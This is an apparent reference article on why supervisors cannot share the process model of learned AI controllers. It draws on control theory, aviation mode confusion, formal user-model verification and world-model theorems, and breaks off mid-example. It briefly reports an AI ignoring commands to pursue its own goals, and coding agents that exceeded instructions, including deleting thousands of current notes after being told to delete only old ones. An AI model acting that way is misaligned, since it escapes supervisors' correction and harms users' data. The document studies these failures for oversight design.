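# Why the shared-model assumption of control theory fails for AI controllers with opaque internal models

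## Control loops and the models inside them

A controller chooses actions to keep a process within bounds. It can be a device such as a thermostat, a program, a person or an organisation. It acts on the controlled process, which control engineers also call the plant. To choose sensible actions, a controller relies on a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the process and how the process responds. Many automatic controllers work under a supervisor, a person or body that oversees the controller and can correct or stop it.

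The shared-model assumption is that the supervisor knows the controller's process model, or enough of it to interpret and predict the controller's actions. Engineers have seldom had to defend this assumption, because they usually wrote the model themselves or could state it in the same terms as the process, such as levels, temperatures and speeds. Learned controllers put it in doubt because their behaviour and process model come from training rather than a written design. Such a controller may have a model that is accurate enough for the decisions that rest on it, but that nobody wrote or can read. If the controller then does something unexpected, the supervisor cannot easily tell whether the action is well-founded or a mistake.

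### The loop

In a simple control loop, a controller must keep the water level in a tank at 50 centimetres while people draw water from it. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to the controller, which compares it with 50 and speeds up or slows the pump that fills the tank. The level changes, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. The pump is the actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. The measurement sent back to the controller is feedback. The water that people draw is a disturbance, an influence on the process that the controller does not control.

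In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2016) treats accidents as failures of loops like this one and gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, here the 50 centimetres. It must be able to affect the process, which it does through the pump, and to find out the state of the process, which it does through the sensor. It must also be, or contain, a model of the process. For the tank, that model needs only the current level, the target, and the rule that pumping raises the level. The model must also account for any delays. If a long pipe joins the pump to the tank, some of the water already pumped has yet to arrive, and a controller whose model omits the pipe will keep pumping and overshoot.

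In control theory, a system's "state" is a set of facts about the present which, together with all future inputs, fixes all future outputs. For the idealised tank, the level alone is enough. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, calls the model's state "something of a fiction" and warns that this exactness belongs to the model, not the plant. A real tank has ripples, evaporation and a valve that does not quite close, and no short list of numbers captures all of them.

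### Estimating the state

Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so engineers estimate the rest with an observer, an algorithm that works from the inputs to a process and its measured outputs. Chen, in *Observer and Observer State Feedback*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, starts from a process that obeys two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here k counts time steps, x(k) is the state at step k (in general a column of several numbers), u(k) is the input and y(k) is the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the input changes it, and C how the state shows up in the measurement. The observer keeps an estimate of the state, x̂(k), and updates it at every step:

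x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L[y(k) − C x̂(k)]

The terms A x̂(k) + B u(k) are the model's prediction. The bracket holds the difference between the actual measurement and the one the estimate implied. The designer chooses the matrix L, which sets how strongly that difference corrects the estimate.

Now write e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) for the error of the estimate. Subtracting the observer's equation from the equation for the process removes B u(k), because the pump and the observer receive the same command. Putting C x(k) in place of y(k) then leaves

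e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k)

For the tank, each matrix is a single number. The level stays the same unless water is added or removed, so A = 1. The sensor reports the level directly, so C = 1. With L = 0.5, A − LC is 0.5 and the error halves at every step. Suppose the level is 50, the pump is off, nobody is drawing water, and the estimate starts at 42. The first reading is 8 higher than predicted, so the observer adds half of that and the estimate moves to 46. The next two steps bring it to 48 and 49, and the error falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

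With a perfect sensor, L = 1 would remove the error in one step. But real readings jitter, and L = 1 would pass all the jitter into the estimate. With L = 0, the observer never corrects its estimate. The tank's error would stay at 8, and in an unstable process the error would grow, which is why Chen's notes call uncorrected observers unworkable in practice.

Correction also needs measurements that carry enough information about the state. If two tanks are separate and only one has a sensor, no choice of L will reveal the level in the other. If the unmeasured tank drains into the measured one, the rate at which the measured tank fills depends on the other's level, so an observer can estimate it. Control engineers call the state observable in this case. Chen's notes state the theorem that, for an observable system, the designer can choose L so that the error dies out as fast as desired.

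This assumes that the observer's A, B and C match the process. Suppose the tank springs a leak that drains 1 centimetre per step, and the observer's model omits it. The error now follows e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) − 1 and settles at −2, so the estimate stays 2 centimetres too high. An engineer who knows the equations can diagnose the leak without inspecting the tank. With a correct model and a quiet sensor, the bracketed difference would fade to zero. Here it stays at −2, and multiplying it by L gives −1, the loss per step that the model leaves out.

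The controller's actions are just as easy to interpret. A common design sets the input by the rule u = −K x̂ + v, where K determines how strongly the estimate affects the command and v is an outside instruction such as a new target. Chen's notes prove that an engineer can design K and L separately without either interfering with the other. If the pump behaves oddly, there are only a few possible causes (the estimate, the gains, the instruction, the matrices), and an engineer can interpret each one in terms of centimetres of water.

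### Process models and accidents

In Leveson's usage, a process model can be held in a program's variables or in a person's head as a mental model, and it need not consist of equations. *Engineering a Safer World* requires either form to include the relationships that should hold among the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change. The number of variables needed ranges from one or two for a thermostat to a great many for air traffic control.

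Accidents happen when a controller's model does not match the process it controls. On the Mars Polar Lander, the software treated sensor noise as touchdown and shut down the descent engines too early. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car deck doors were shut. Both commands made sense given the controller's model. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a mismatch can lead a controller to give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give a correct one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. These four errors became the checklist for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control loops.

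A controller's model can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong because feedback is missing, late or inaccurate, or because the controller mishandles good feedback. On the Ariane 501 rocket, the attitude control software mistook an error message from another unit for flight data, and the onboard computer sent unsafe commands to the engine nozzles.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in which nearly everyone's model was wrong at once. Operators were restarting a reactor after a catalyst change, and the procedure was to warm it with ethylbenzene. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once established this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor had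 too few temperature sensors to reveal hotspots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the start-up was going slowly and added heat. An automatic protection system then closed the gas discharge, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

The people at Moerdijk did share a model, and it was false, so agreement on a model is no evidence that it is sound. A learned controller could instead have a sound model that the people in charge do not share.

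### What "sharing a model" can mean

The phrase "shared model" easily runs together three claims:

- The controller has a model of the process.
- The engineer or supervisor knows that model.
- Where the controlled process is itself a controller, the two levels hold consistent models.

Whether a controller has a model is separate from whether people know that model or think it is accurate. The observer in the tank has a model in its A, B and C even if the engineer who wrote them has retired and lost the notes. A supervisor may know what model a controller uses and also know that it is out of date.

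Two controllers' models can be consistent without being identical. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an oil refinery, whose manager needs a model of the state of the safety equipment and the training of the staff. The chief executive of the parent company needs a far less detailed model of each refinery and a broader one of all of them. This difference is harmless as long as the two models do not lead to contradictory conclusions about something on which both people act.

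The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore shows a harmful inconsistency between the automation's mode, which was definite throughout, and the pilot's picture of it. The pilot disconnected his flight director on the approach and assumed that the copilot would do the same, which would have left the automation controlling airspeed. The copilot did not, and the automation went into a different descent mode, which contributed to the aircraft coming down short of the runway.

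Software designers can build in some consistency. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) studies programs that monitor and reconfigure other systems while those systems run. The parts of such a managing program use a common store of knowledge, which Diemert and Weber regard as a literal "shared process model." The store keeps the parts consistent with one another, but it does not ensure that its contents match the system being managed. In one example, the managing program picks settings for a water heater's controller from a fixed list, and each setting is safe only under certain conditions. If the part that monitors the inflow is late in recording a change, the other parts work from the stale entry and may pick a setting that overheats the water.

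The tank and the heater play no part in any such agreement, because a physical plant has no model of its controller. An observer "shares" the dynamics of a tank only in the sense that the same numbers describe both. With learned controllers, the failure concerns what the supervisor knows about the controller's model and whether the models at the two levels are consistent. It can therefore occur even when the controller's model of the plant is excellent.

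"Shared-model assumption" is a descriptive label for a working premise that no theorem supports. The error law above holds whether or not anyone can read A, and the theorems about whether regulators need models concern the regulator, not the person supervising it. Even in conventional engineering, the premise was only roughly true. A designer's model is an idealisation made before the plant is built. It might use a valve's average closing time, for instance, while real valves vary around that average. Operators learn a version of this model in training, then revise it from experience as the plant changes. How much of a controller's model a supervisor must know can be tested formally, but engineers relied on the premise without waiting for such tests.

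Engineers rely heavily on this premise, as their design advice shows. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends that automation display its internal state, its control actions and its assumptions about the system's state, and that it make decisions in a manner and at a rate that operators can follow. Engineers can act on this advice when the controller's assumptions are expressed as levels, modes and valve positions. It is much less clear what they should display when the assumptions exist only as patterns of activity in a trained network.

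### Rough models and good control

A controller can often do its job with a poor model. If the tank's pump runs when the water is below 50 centimetres and stops when it is above, the level will stay near 50, even though the rule includes nothing about the tank's width or how people use the water. Feedback corrects errors even when the controller does not model their causes. Robust control, a branch of control theory, also guarantees performance across a stated range of model errors.

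Bitmead describes control models as deliberate distortions made to suit a purpose. In one of his examples, engineers wanted to cancel the vibration that a helicopter's rotor causes in the airframe, at between 16.15 and 17.85 cycles per second. They measured the damping system's response at 21 frequencies and fitted a simple second-order model. The model closely matches the timing of the real response in that narrow band, and Bitmead judges it close to ideal for the task, although nobody would trust it to predict much else. For a small self-balancing robot, a motor model with two adjustable parameters was enough. Some widely used tuning rules start from cruder approximations.

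Even if rough models suffice for control, people sometimes need to know the controller's model. The guarantees of robust control apply to model errors that an engineer has quantified, and it is hard to bound the errors of a model that one cannot state. The successes of rough models also concern whether the process stays within limits, whereas a supervisor often has to judge a single action before seeing its results.

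Independent measurements help with that judgement up to a point. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts several incidents at the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air defence command, in which a computer working from bad information indicated a nuclear attack. The staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that the sensors were working and had detected no missiles, and concluded that the computer was wrong. They did not need to know how the computer had reached its result, because other instruments could check the present fact in dispute. A dispute about whether the pump should stop now because of what the water will do in an hour is harder to settle, since it depends on a prediction, which no sensor can measure. The shared-model assumption therefore matters most in supervision, especially where the controller acts on its predictions.

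### AI as controller and as controlled process

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system in a control structure can be the controller of a process or the process that people are trying to control. A learned controller in charge of the tank is both. In the lower loop, the AI reads the level and sets the pump. In the upper loop, people watch the AI and the tank together, and they act on the AI by changing its instructions, adding safeguards around it, replacing it with another version or shutting it down.

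The layering is older than AI. In introductory slides on STPA, Thomas (2024) places a human operator above automatic controllers, which act on turbines and pumps. Leveson observes that operators today mostly monitor the automation that runs the equipment, which takes harder problem-solving than following a fixed procedure. She expects AI to make the resulting problems worse.

A learned controller changes the content of the upper loop's process model. Someone who supervises a conventional flow controller can, with enough patience, include its equations in their own model of the plant. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding of the process, acquired in training and later fine-tuning, and this does not come with a written specification that the supervisor could copy. Their detailed analysis covers only the AI's role as part of a system that people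 control, and leaves its role as controller for later work. Even so, their list of ways to lose control includes two cases that are relevant to the tank. The AI may ignore a command because it recognises that obeying would put the process in a hazardous state, or because it is pursuing its own goals. If the learned controller stops the pump at 45 centimetres and will not restart it, a supervisor who sees only the level and the pump cannot tell which case this is, or whether the controller has simply made a mistake.

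## What a human supervisor must know about an automatic controller

Airline pilots have supervised automatic controllers for decades, often without being able to explain what the controllers did. When airliners first got automated flight systems, the researcher Earl Wiener found that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, how they had got into the situation and what would happen next. Pilots still ask such questions, according to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* by Barshi, Degani and colleagues.

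Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, wrote one description of what the automation does and another of what the pilot thinks it does, then checked whether the pilot could ever be misled. Their work makes the shared-model assumption precise and shows that a supervisor often needs only a small part of what the designer knows.

### Mode confusion

A modern autopilot has many modes. One holds an altitude, another climbs to a target altitude, and another climbs at a set rate with no target. The same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, use the term mode confusion for when a user thinks the system is doing one thing but it is doing another. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, attributes the problem to difficulty in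 identifying the current mode, understanding how the automation behaves in it, and predicting what comes next.

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2008) quotes a crew's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aircraft was passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when air traffic control cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the autopilot had already begun to level off for 27,000, and in that mode the new setting cancelled the level-off without starting a descent. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, with no target and no warning. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control asked for their altitude, by which time they were at 28,500 feet.

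On the Boeing 737 MAX, the same pilot action could work or fail depending on which automatic system was active. An electric motor moves the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, which can push the nose down. The motor takes commands from several systems, including the autopilot and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing designed to make the control column feel as it did on the earlier 737NG. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can stop the motor by pulling back on the column. If MCAS pushes the nose down, the same pull does not stop the motor, because the switch that would stop it does not work while MCAS is active. Barshi and colleagues point out that the designers could predict this completely, but a pilot who did not know which system was acting could not predict whether pulling would help.

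The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations with a thumb switch on the control yoke, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter MCAS strongly enough. A faulty sensor had also set off a continuous stall warning at take-off, and Barshi and colleagues see signs that stress had narrowed the pilots' attention.

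Automation can also deprive pilots of information about the aircraft. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, recalls an autopilot that had separated the joystick from the control surfaces, the moving parts that steer an aircraft. Test pilots were uncomfortable with it because they could no longer feel forces through the stick, which they had partly relied on to judge the aircraft's condition. Gopinath proposed leaving the autopilot in charge of the surfaces and driving the joystick from an observer's estimate of the aircraft's state, computed from the available measurements. A switch would return control to the pilot. Gopinath tells the story from memory and gives no test results.

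With this remedy, pilots would know what the aircraft was doing, but not what the autopilot would do next. The crew that climbed past 27,000 feet could have read their altitude at any moment, but they did not know how the autopilot would respond to a new setting once the level-off had begun.

### Running the two models together

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann distinguish two models. The machine model describes the automation's actual behaviour as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The user model is the supervisor's simplified model of the same behaviour, built from manuals, training and experience. It need not include the controller's process model. For example, a pilot can predict that the autopilot will level off at 27,000 feet without knowing how it calculates the manoeuvre.

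The task determines how much the user model must contain. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a small machine that starts in state 1. When the user triggers an event α, the machine goes to state 2 if a condition C1 is true and to state 3 if it is false. From either state it then moves to state 5 by itself, but from state 3 a second condition, C2, determines whether it passes through state 4 first.

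To reach state 5, the user only needs to know that α leads there. To reach it reliably by way of state 3, the user must also know about C1 and have a display that shows whether C1 is true, because neither is enough alone. The user doesn't need to know about C2 for either task.

To check a user model, Degani and Heymann run it alongside the machine model and work out every pair of states that the two can reach together. When the user can observe an event, both models move. If two different machine events look the same to the user, the machine follows the real event and the user model follows the label they have in common. If an event is hidden, only the machine moves. The user model fails the check if the pair can reach either of these:

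- An **error state**, in which the models disagree about whether the situation is acceptable. The task divides the machine's states into legal and illegal ones, and the user model might indicate a legal state while the machine is in an illegal one.
- A **blocking state**, in which the machine can produce an event that the user model rules out.

In the worked example, the machine has five states, 1 to 5, and the user model has three, A, B and C. The events α, β, γ, δ and μ move the machine between its states, and the user can observe all of them except μ. The machine starts in state 1 and the user model in A, so the first pair is 1A. After three δ events, the machine is back in state 1 but the user model is in B, so the pair is 1B. Then α moves the machine to state 4, while the user model stays in B. The pair 4B is an error state because state 4 is illegal, while B stands for a legal situation.

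A user with this model could follow every visible event correctly and still be wrong about the machine's state. The model and the machine diverge before α, when the three δ events return the machine to its starting state but leave the user model in a different one. Nothing illegal has happened at 1B, so a user who watches only for bad outcomes gets no warning. The same run also reveals a blocking state. Another three-state user model passes the test, so the first model fails because of how it groups the machine's states, and a better grouping can fix it without adding detail.

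The check covers every sequence of events the two models allow, including ones nobody would think to try in a simulator. If the check passes, the user model is adequate for the stated task, provided the machine model is correct and the user thinks as the user model describes.

### A mismatch in an airliner's manual

Degani and Heymann applied the method to the modes that control climbing and descending in a real airliner's autopilot. They built the machine model from extensive tests in a flight simulator and took the user model from the aircraft's manual. They studied only a fragment of the autopilot, small enough to check by hand, and still found a mismatch involving the "capture" mode, in which the autopilot levels off at the target altitude.

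The pilot can dial in a new altitude during capture. In a climb, the autopilot compares the new setting with the altitude at which capture began. If the setting is higher, the autopilot treats it as the new target, but if it is lower, the autopilot drops the target and the aircraft keeps climbing without a limit. In the user model, the autopilot compares the new setting with the aircraft's current altitude instead.

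Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet began capture at 26,400 and is now at 26,700. The pilot dials in 26,500. The user model predicts an unlimited climb because 26,500 is below the aircraft, but the autopilot takes 26,500 as its new target because it is above 26,400. The user model's prediction matches the autopilot's behavior for any setting above 26,700 or below 26,400, but not for settings in between.

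Pilots would find it hard to allow for this. Degani and colleagues list what the cockpit shows about these modes: the current altitude, the selected altitude, the selected vertical speed and the active mode. The altitude at which capture began is not on the list, and it changes from one climb to the next. Rearranged for a climb, their condition for starting capture is that the distance left to the target has shrunk to

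v² / (2Ng)

where v is the rate of climb, g is the acceleration due to gravity and N is the acceleration of the level-off manoeuvre as a multiple of g. A car's braking distance follows the same pattern, so doubling the rate of climb makes capture begin four times as far from the target. If N is 0.05, for instance, capture begins about 345 feet below the target in a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, and about 1,380 feet below it at 4,000 feet per minute.

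The crew's report of overshooting 27,000 feet only partly illustrates this mismatch. They dialled in 24,000 feet, far below both the current altitude and the altitude at which capture began, so the rule in the user model would have predicted the unlimited climb, but the pilots seem not to have had that rule in mind. A correct manual would not have helped them unless they also remembered it and noticed that the autopilot had entered capture.

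### The full-control condition

Combéfis and Pecheur generalised the approach. Instead of checking a user model against one task, they ask whether it is good enough for using everything the system offers. They divide events into commands, which the user triggers, observations, which the system triggers and the user can see, and internal events, which the user cannot see at all. A user model allows full control if, after every sequence of visible events that both models can follow,

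A_c(s_U) = A_c(s_M) and A_o(s_M) ⊆ A_o(s_U)

Here s_M is the state of the machine and s_U is the state of the user model. A_c is the set of commands possible in a state, and A_o is the set of possible observations. The first part requires the user to know exactly which commands are available. The second requires the user model to include every observation the system could produce, though it may include others.

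Combéfis and Pecheur treat commands and observations differently because the user controls only the commands. A user who expects a command that does not exist will try it and fail, and one who does not know about a command cannot use it. An expected observation that never comes does much less harm, since they interpret it as an event that the system delays forever, but an observation that the user model rules out would surprise the user.

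The main example is the semi-automatic gearbox of a large vehicle. It has eight internal states, with three gears in the low level, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes levels with a lever. Within a level, the gearbox shifts gears by itself, and the driver hears the engine change speed. Pushing the lever up from first or second gear in the low level leads to medium, but pushing it up from third gear leads to high.

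A driver who tracks only the three levels cannot predict what pushing the lever up from low will do. If the gearbox has gone to high but the driver thinks it is in medium, the driver will wrongly expect to be able to push the lever up again. The smallest user model that allows full control has five states: one for high, one for medium and three for low. The driver does not need to track gears in medium or high, but in low must either count the shifts or have an indicator that shows the gear.

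Combéfis and Pecheur wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest user model. It groups the machine's states that offer the same commands, then splits any group whose members respond differently to the same event in ways that matter to the user, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. They modelled a household air conditioner from its manual, and the algorithm reduced the model from 154 states and 885 transitions to 27 states and 150 transitions. The user can ignore the fan speed, the swing of the air vents and whether the cooling is running at a given moment.

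The user cannot ignore the temperature setting in this model, because the "up" button is unavailable at the highest setting and the "down" button at the lowest. Leaving the temperature out gives an even smaller user model, which still predicts the operating mode correctly but does not allow full control. If the engineers instead describe the buttons as always available but sometimes without effect, the smaller model does allow full control. What the user must know about the same air conditioner therefore depends partly on how engineers describe it.

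For some systems, no user model allows full control. Suppose that after a certain command, the only possible next event is sometimes β and sometimes γ, and the user cannot see which. If β and γ are observations, the user can wait to see which occurs, but if they are commands, the user cannot know which one is available, and no training will help. A designer would have to change the machine or add a display. For the 737 MAX, Barshi and colleagues suggest a conspicuous mode display, an alert or better training to make the gap visible.

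### Scaling up to a full autopilot

The largest test of the full-control techniques used a NASA prototype that partially models the autopilot of a Boeing 777, with 38 tables of logic covering the aircraft's direction, vertical movement and airspeed. In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) found that their techniques could not scale to the whole model because its many variables, each with a large range of values, produced too many combinations to analyse. They worked on parts of the autopilot instead, and had to replace unlimited ranges of values with simplified ones.

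Analyzing the parts was still useful. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, but the smallest user model for it had only 25 states and 180 transitions. For the airspeed logic, the algorithm could not produce a user model. It returned a sequence of events showing why, from which Combéfis and colleagues found a possible mode confusion.

These results do not show how large a user model for the whole autopilot would be. If three parts needed 25 states each and did not affect one another, the combined model would have 15,625 states, but a pilot could remember it as three 25-state models. If the parts did affect one another, the pilot would also have to learn those interactions.

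Even a small user model describes what an ideal operator would know. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) says that full-control models capture what a perfect operator should understand but don't explain how real operators could learn it. It proposes teaching such a model in smaller units, each enough to control some of the system's features. The 2014 analysis also assumes that the operator sees every observation, but real operators miss some. Barshi and colleagues note that a user model can fade with time and break down under fatigue or stress.

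### What a learned controller lacks

The method works only under certain conditions, which Degani and colleagues set out:

- Engineers have a formal model of the machine's behaviour.
- The machine is deterministic, so that each event in a given state has only one possible outcome.
- Someone has specified the tasks formally.
- The controls allow the user to carry out those tasks.
- Someone can write down the user's knowledge as a formal model.

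A learned controller for the water tank could meet most of the method's requirements. The task is to keep the level at 50 centimetres, the supervisor can start and stop the controller, and the supervisor's expectations are easy to write down. A trained network is also deterministic if its weights are fixed and it makes no random choices. But it lacks a usable machine model, because the weights that determine its behaviour are not divided into modes and events that an engineer could list and a supervisor could learn. The method also handles only discrete events, and a tank's level changes continuously. Degani and Heymann left systems that involve timing or continuous change as an open problem.

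The machine model in the autopilot study came from simulator tests. Engineers could test a learned controller in the same way to build the model they lack. But the autopilot had a handful of named modes, and the cockpit display showed which one was active. Testers do not know in advance how many distinct behaviours a learned controller has, so they cannot be sure when they have found them all.

An algorithm that learns the user model would have the same problem. Combéfis and colleagues describe one that generates sequences of events and uses the machine model to determine whether each must, may or cannot be part of the user model. Testing an opaque controller can show that a sequence may occur, but no finite number of tests can show in general that it cannot.

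Learning can more easily supply a model of the human. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) reports that formal methods have succeeded where engineers can model a system's dynamics and control logic precisely. It then describes a way to learn the human model, in which a program that simulates human thinking generates behaviour and a learning algorithm condenses that behaviour into a finite set of states. The method still needs a model of the automation to compare with the human model.

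AI agents that carry out a person's instructions on a computer meet fewer of the conditions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that earlier research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of automation with fixed functions. People now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. A request to tidy up some files does not specify which results are legal and which are illegal, so nobody can say what counts as an error state.

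Many of these agents are also nondeterministic because their language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Under the full-control condition, some randomness is acceptable if it affects only what the user observes, but it is a problem if it affects which commands remain available, such as whether the user can still undo a deletion. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, reports that participants were surprised when the agent wrote files or sent emails without warning. The study compares this to pilots' confusion when their automation took correct but unexpected actions, and notes that the agent's possible actions are broader and harder to anticipate than those of cockpit automation.

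It is also harder to write down what the user of such an agent believes. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, used public reports to reconstruct 30 episodes in which an AI coding agent departed from what its user expected. The users based their expectations on different things, including rules enforced by code, instructions written to the agent, the product's documentation and the agent's past habits. In 17 episodes, the control they relied on existed and worked as built, but they could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan selected the episodes for their detailed records, so the counts do not measure how common such failures are.

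Some of these failures closely resemble cockpit mode confusion. In one case, a user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool, not when it edited files through typed commands. Conventional software decides when to load the rules, so an engineer could write a machine model of that part and check it as Degani and Heymann did. In another of Yan's cases, a user told the agent to delete only old notes and to show a list first, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones. Whether the agent obeys such an instruction depends on its trained model, and no code contains a rule that an engineer could copy into a machine model.

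## What learned controllers model, and how accurately

A trained network may contain a process model even without written rules. Some theorists have tried to prove that anything that controls a process well must contain a model of it. If they were right, a supervisor who couldn't read a controller's model could still infer from its good performance that the model was sound. Experimenters have looked for models inside trained networks and tested their accuracy.

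### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." They claimed much more in the title than they proved, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay that reconstructs their argument.

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the system's condition, which varies at random. R is the regulator's response to S, which it measures without error. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. For the water tank, S could be how much water people are drawing, R the speed of the pump and Z the resulting water level.

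Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it meets two criteria. It must minimize the entropy of the outcome Z, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities of the outcomes are. It must also avoid unnecessary complexity by not choosing at random where a fixed choice would do equally well. They prove that a good regulator always gives the same response R to the same condition S.

Suppose people draw no water, a little or a lot, each a third of the time. The controller keeps the level at 50 centimetres in the first two conditions, but under a heavy draw it chooses at random, with equal probability, between a high speed, which gives a level of 50, and a medium speed, which gives 45. The level is then 50 with probability 5/6 and 45 with probability 1/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the controller always chooses the high speed under a heavy draw, the level is always 50 and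 the entropy falls to zero. The general proof works in the same way. When a random choice leads to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more likely outcome lowers the entropy. If the outcome is the same either way, the randomness is unnecessary and the regulator fails the second criterion.

A regulator can satisfy the theorem by always doing the same thing. If the tank has an overflow pipe at 50 centimetres and a pump that always runs faster than anyone can draw water, the level stays at 50. The entropy is therefore zero, and a constant response counts as a function of S. But the pump's behaviour carries no information about how much water people are drawing, so it would be odd to call it a model of anything. Low entropy also does not guarantee useful control, as in the essay's borrowed example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

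*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) proves a different theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues also object to the word "every", since the original proof leaves out regulators that are needlessly complex. They show that if a controller can keep a process within bounds, an observer can interpret each of the controller's internal states as a belief about what state the process might be in, and changes of internal state as updates to that belief in response to sensor readings. This needs few assumptions, but the belief may be trivial. For the pump that always runs, it could be only that people are drawing some amount of water. Two observers may also attribute different beliefs to the same controller, so a supervisor can't conclude from the theorem that the controller's model is detailed or useful.

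### The internal model principle

*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) gives a more precise result from control engineering. For a linear regulator to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly, it needs feedback of the variable it regulates and a model of the dynamics of the outside signals it must follow or reject.

The tank shows what this model can look like. Suppose people draw 1 centimetre of water per step, so that

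x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) − 1

where x is the level and u is what the pump adds. A controller that uses only the current error, with u = 0.5(50 − x), settles at 48 centimetres. It has to stay 2 centimetres below the target, because otherwise the pump would not run fast enough to replace the water that people draw. Now add a term w that accumulates past errors:

u(k) = 0.5[50 − x(k)] + w(k)

w(k+1) = w(k) + 0.1[50 − x(k)]

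The level can settle only when w stops changing, which happens at exactly 50 centimetres. By then w equals 1, the size of the draw. If the pump wears and delivers a tenth less than the controller commands, w settles at about 1.11 and the level still returns to 50.

Engineers call this integral control. When the error is zero, w stays the same from one step to the next, just as a constant draw does. This behavior is the internal model, and it describes the disturbance, not the tank. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) calls integral control the clearest success of the theory and notes that this model needs no calibration. For a draw with a daily cycle, the controller would need a component that could generate the same cycle. The paper considers it unrealistic to require an exact replica of complicated outside signals.

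Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle for a much wider class of systems. This version requires the system to be stable and to regulate perfectly. It also requires that the outside world drive the controller only when there is an error, and that the controller's behaviour reveal the state of the outside signal. Under these conditions, the controller contains a faithful copy of the dynamics that generate the signal. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine this version's assumptions and find one hard to motivate.

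Some such conditions are unavoidable. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* gives the example of a system that outputs zero for every input and so regulates perfectly without a model. A learned controller rarely regulates perfectly, so the principle does not establish that it has a model. Wonham leaves learning as an open question.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

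*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a "world model", the machine-learning term for roughly what this reference calls a process model. In the theorem, a world model is an approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem rules out, for such agents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and so intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations.

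They make several assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two possible actions.
- The agent can reach every state from every other state.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent observes the state fully.

The agent follows a deterministic policy, a rule that picks its next action from the goal it is given and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal one.

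The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof describes how to extract the estimate. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a clear account of the procedure, which can be applied to the tank. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability that a short burst of the pump raises the level from 49 to 50 centimetres. The burst sometimes fails because people are drawing water. The experimenter lets the agent achieve either of two goals:

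- Start by switching the pump on. Then try the burst from 49 centimetres twenty times, and have it succeed at most k times.
- Start by leaving the pump off. Then try the burst twenty times, and have it succeed more than k times.

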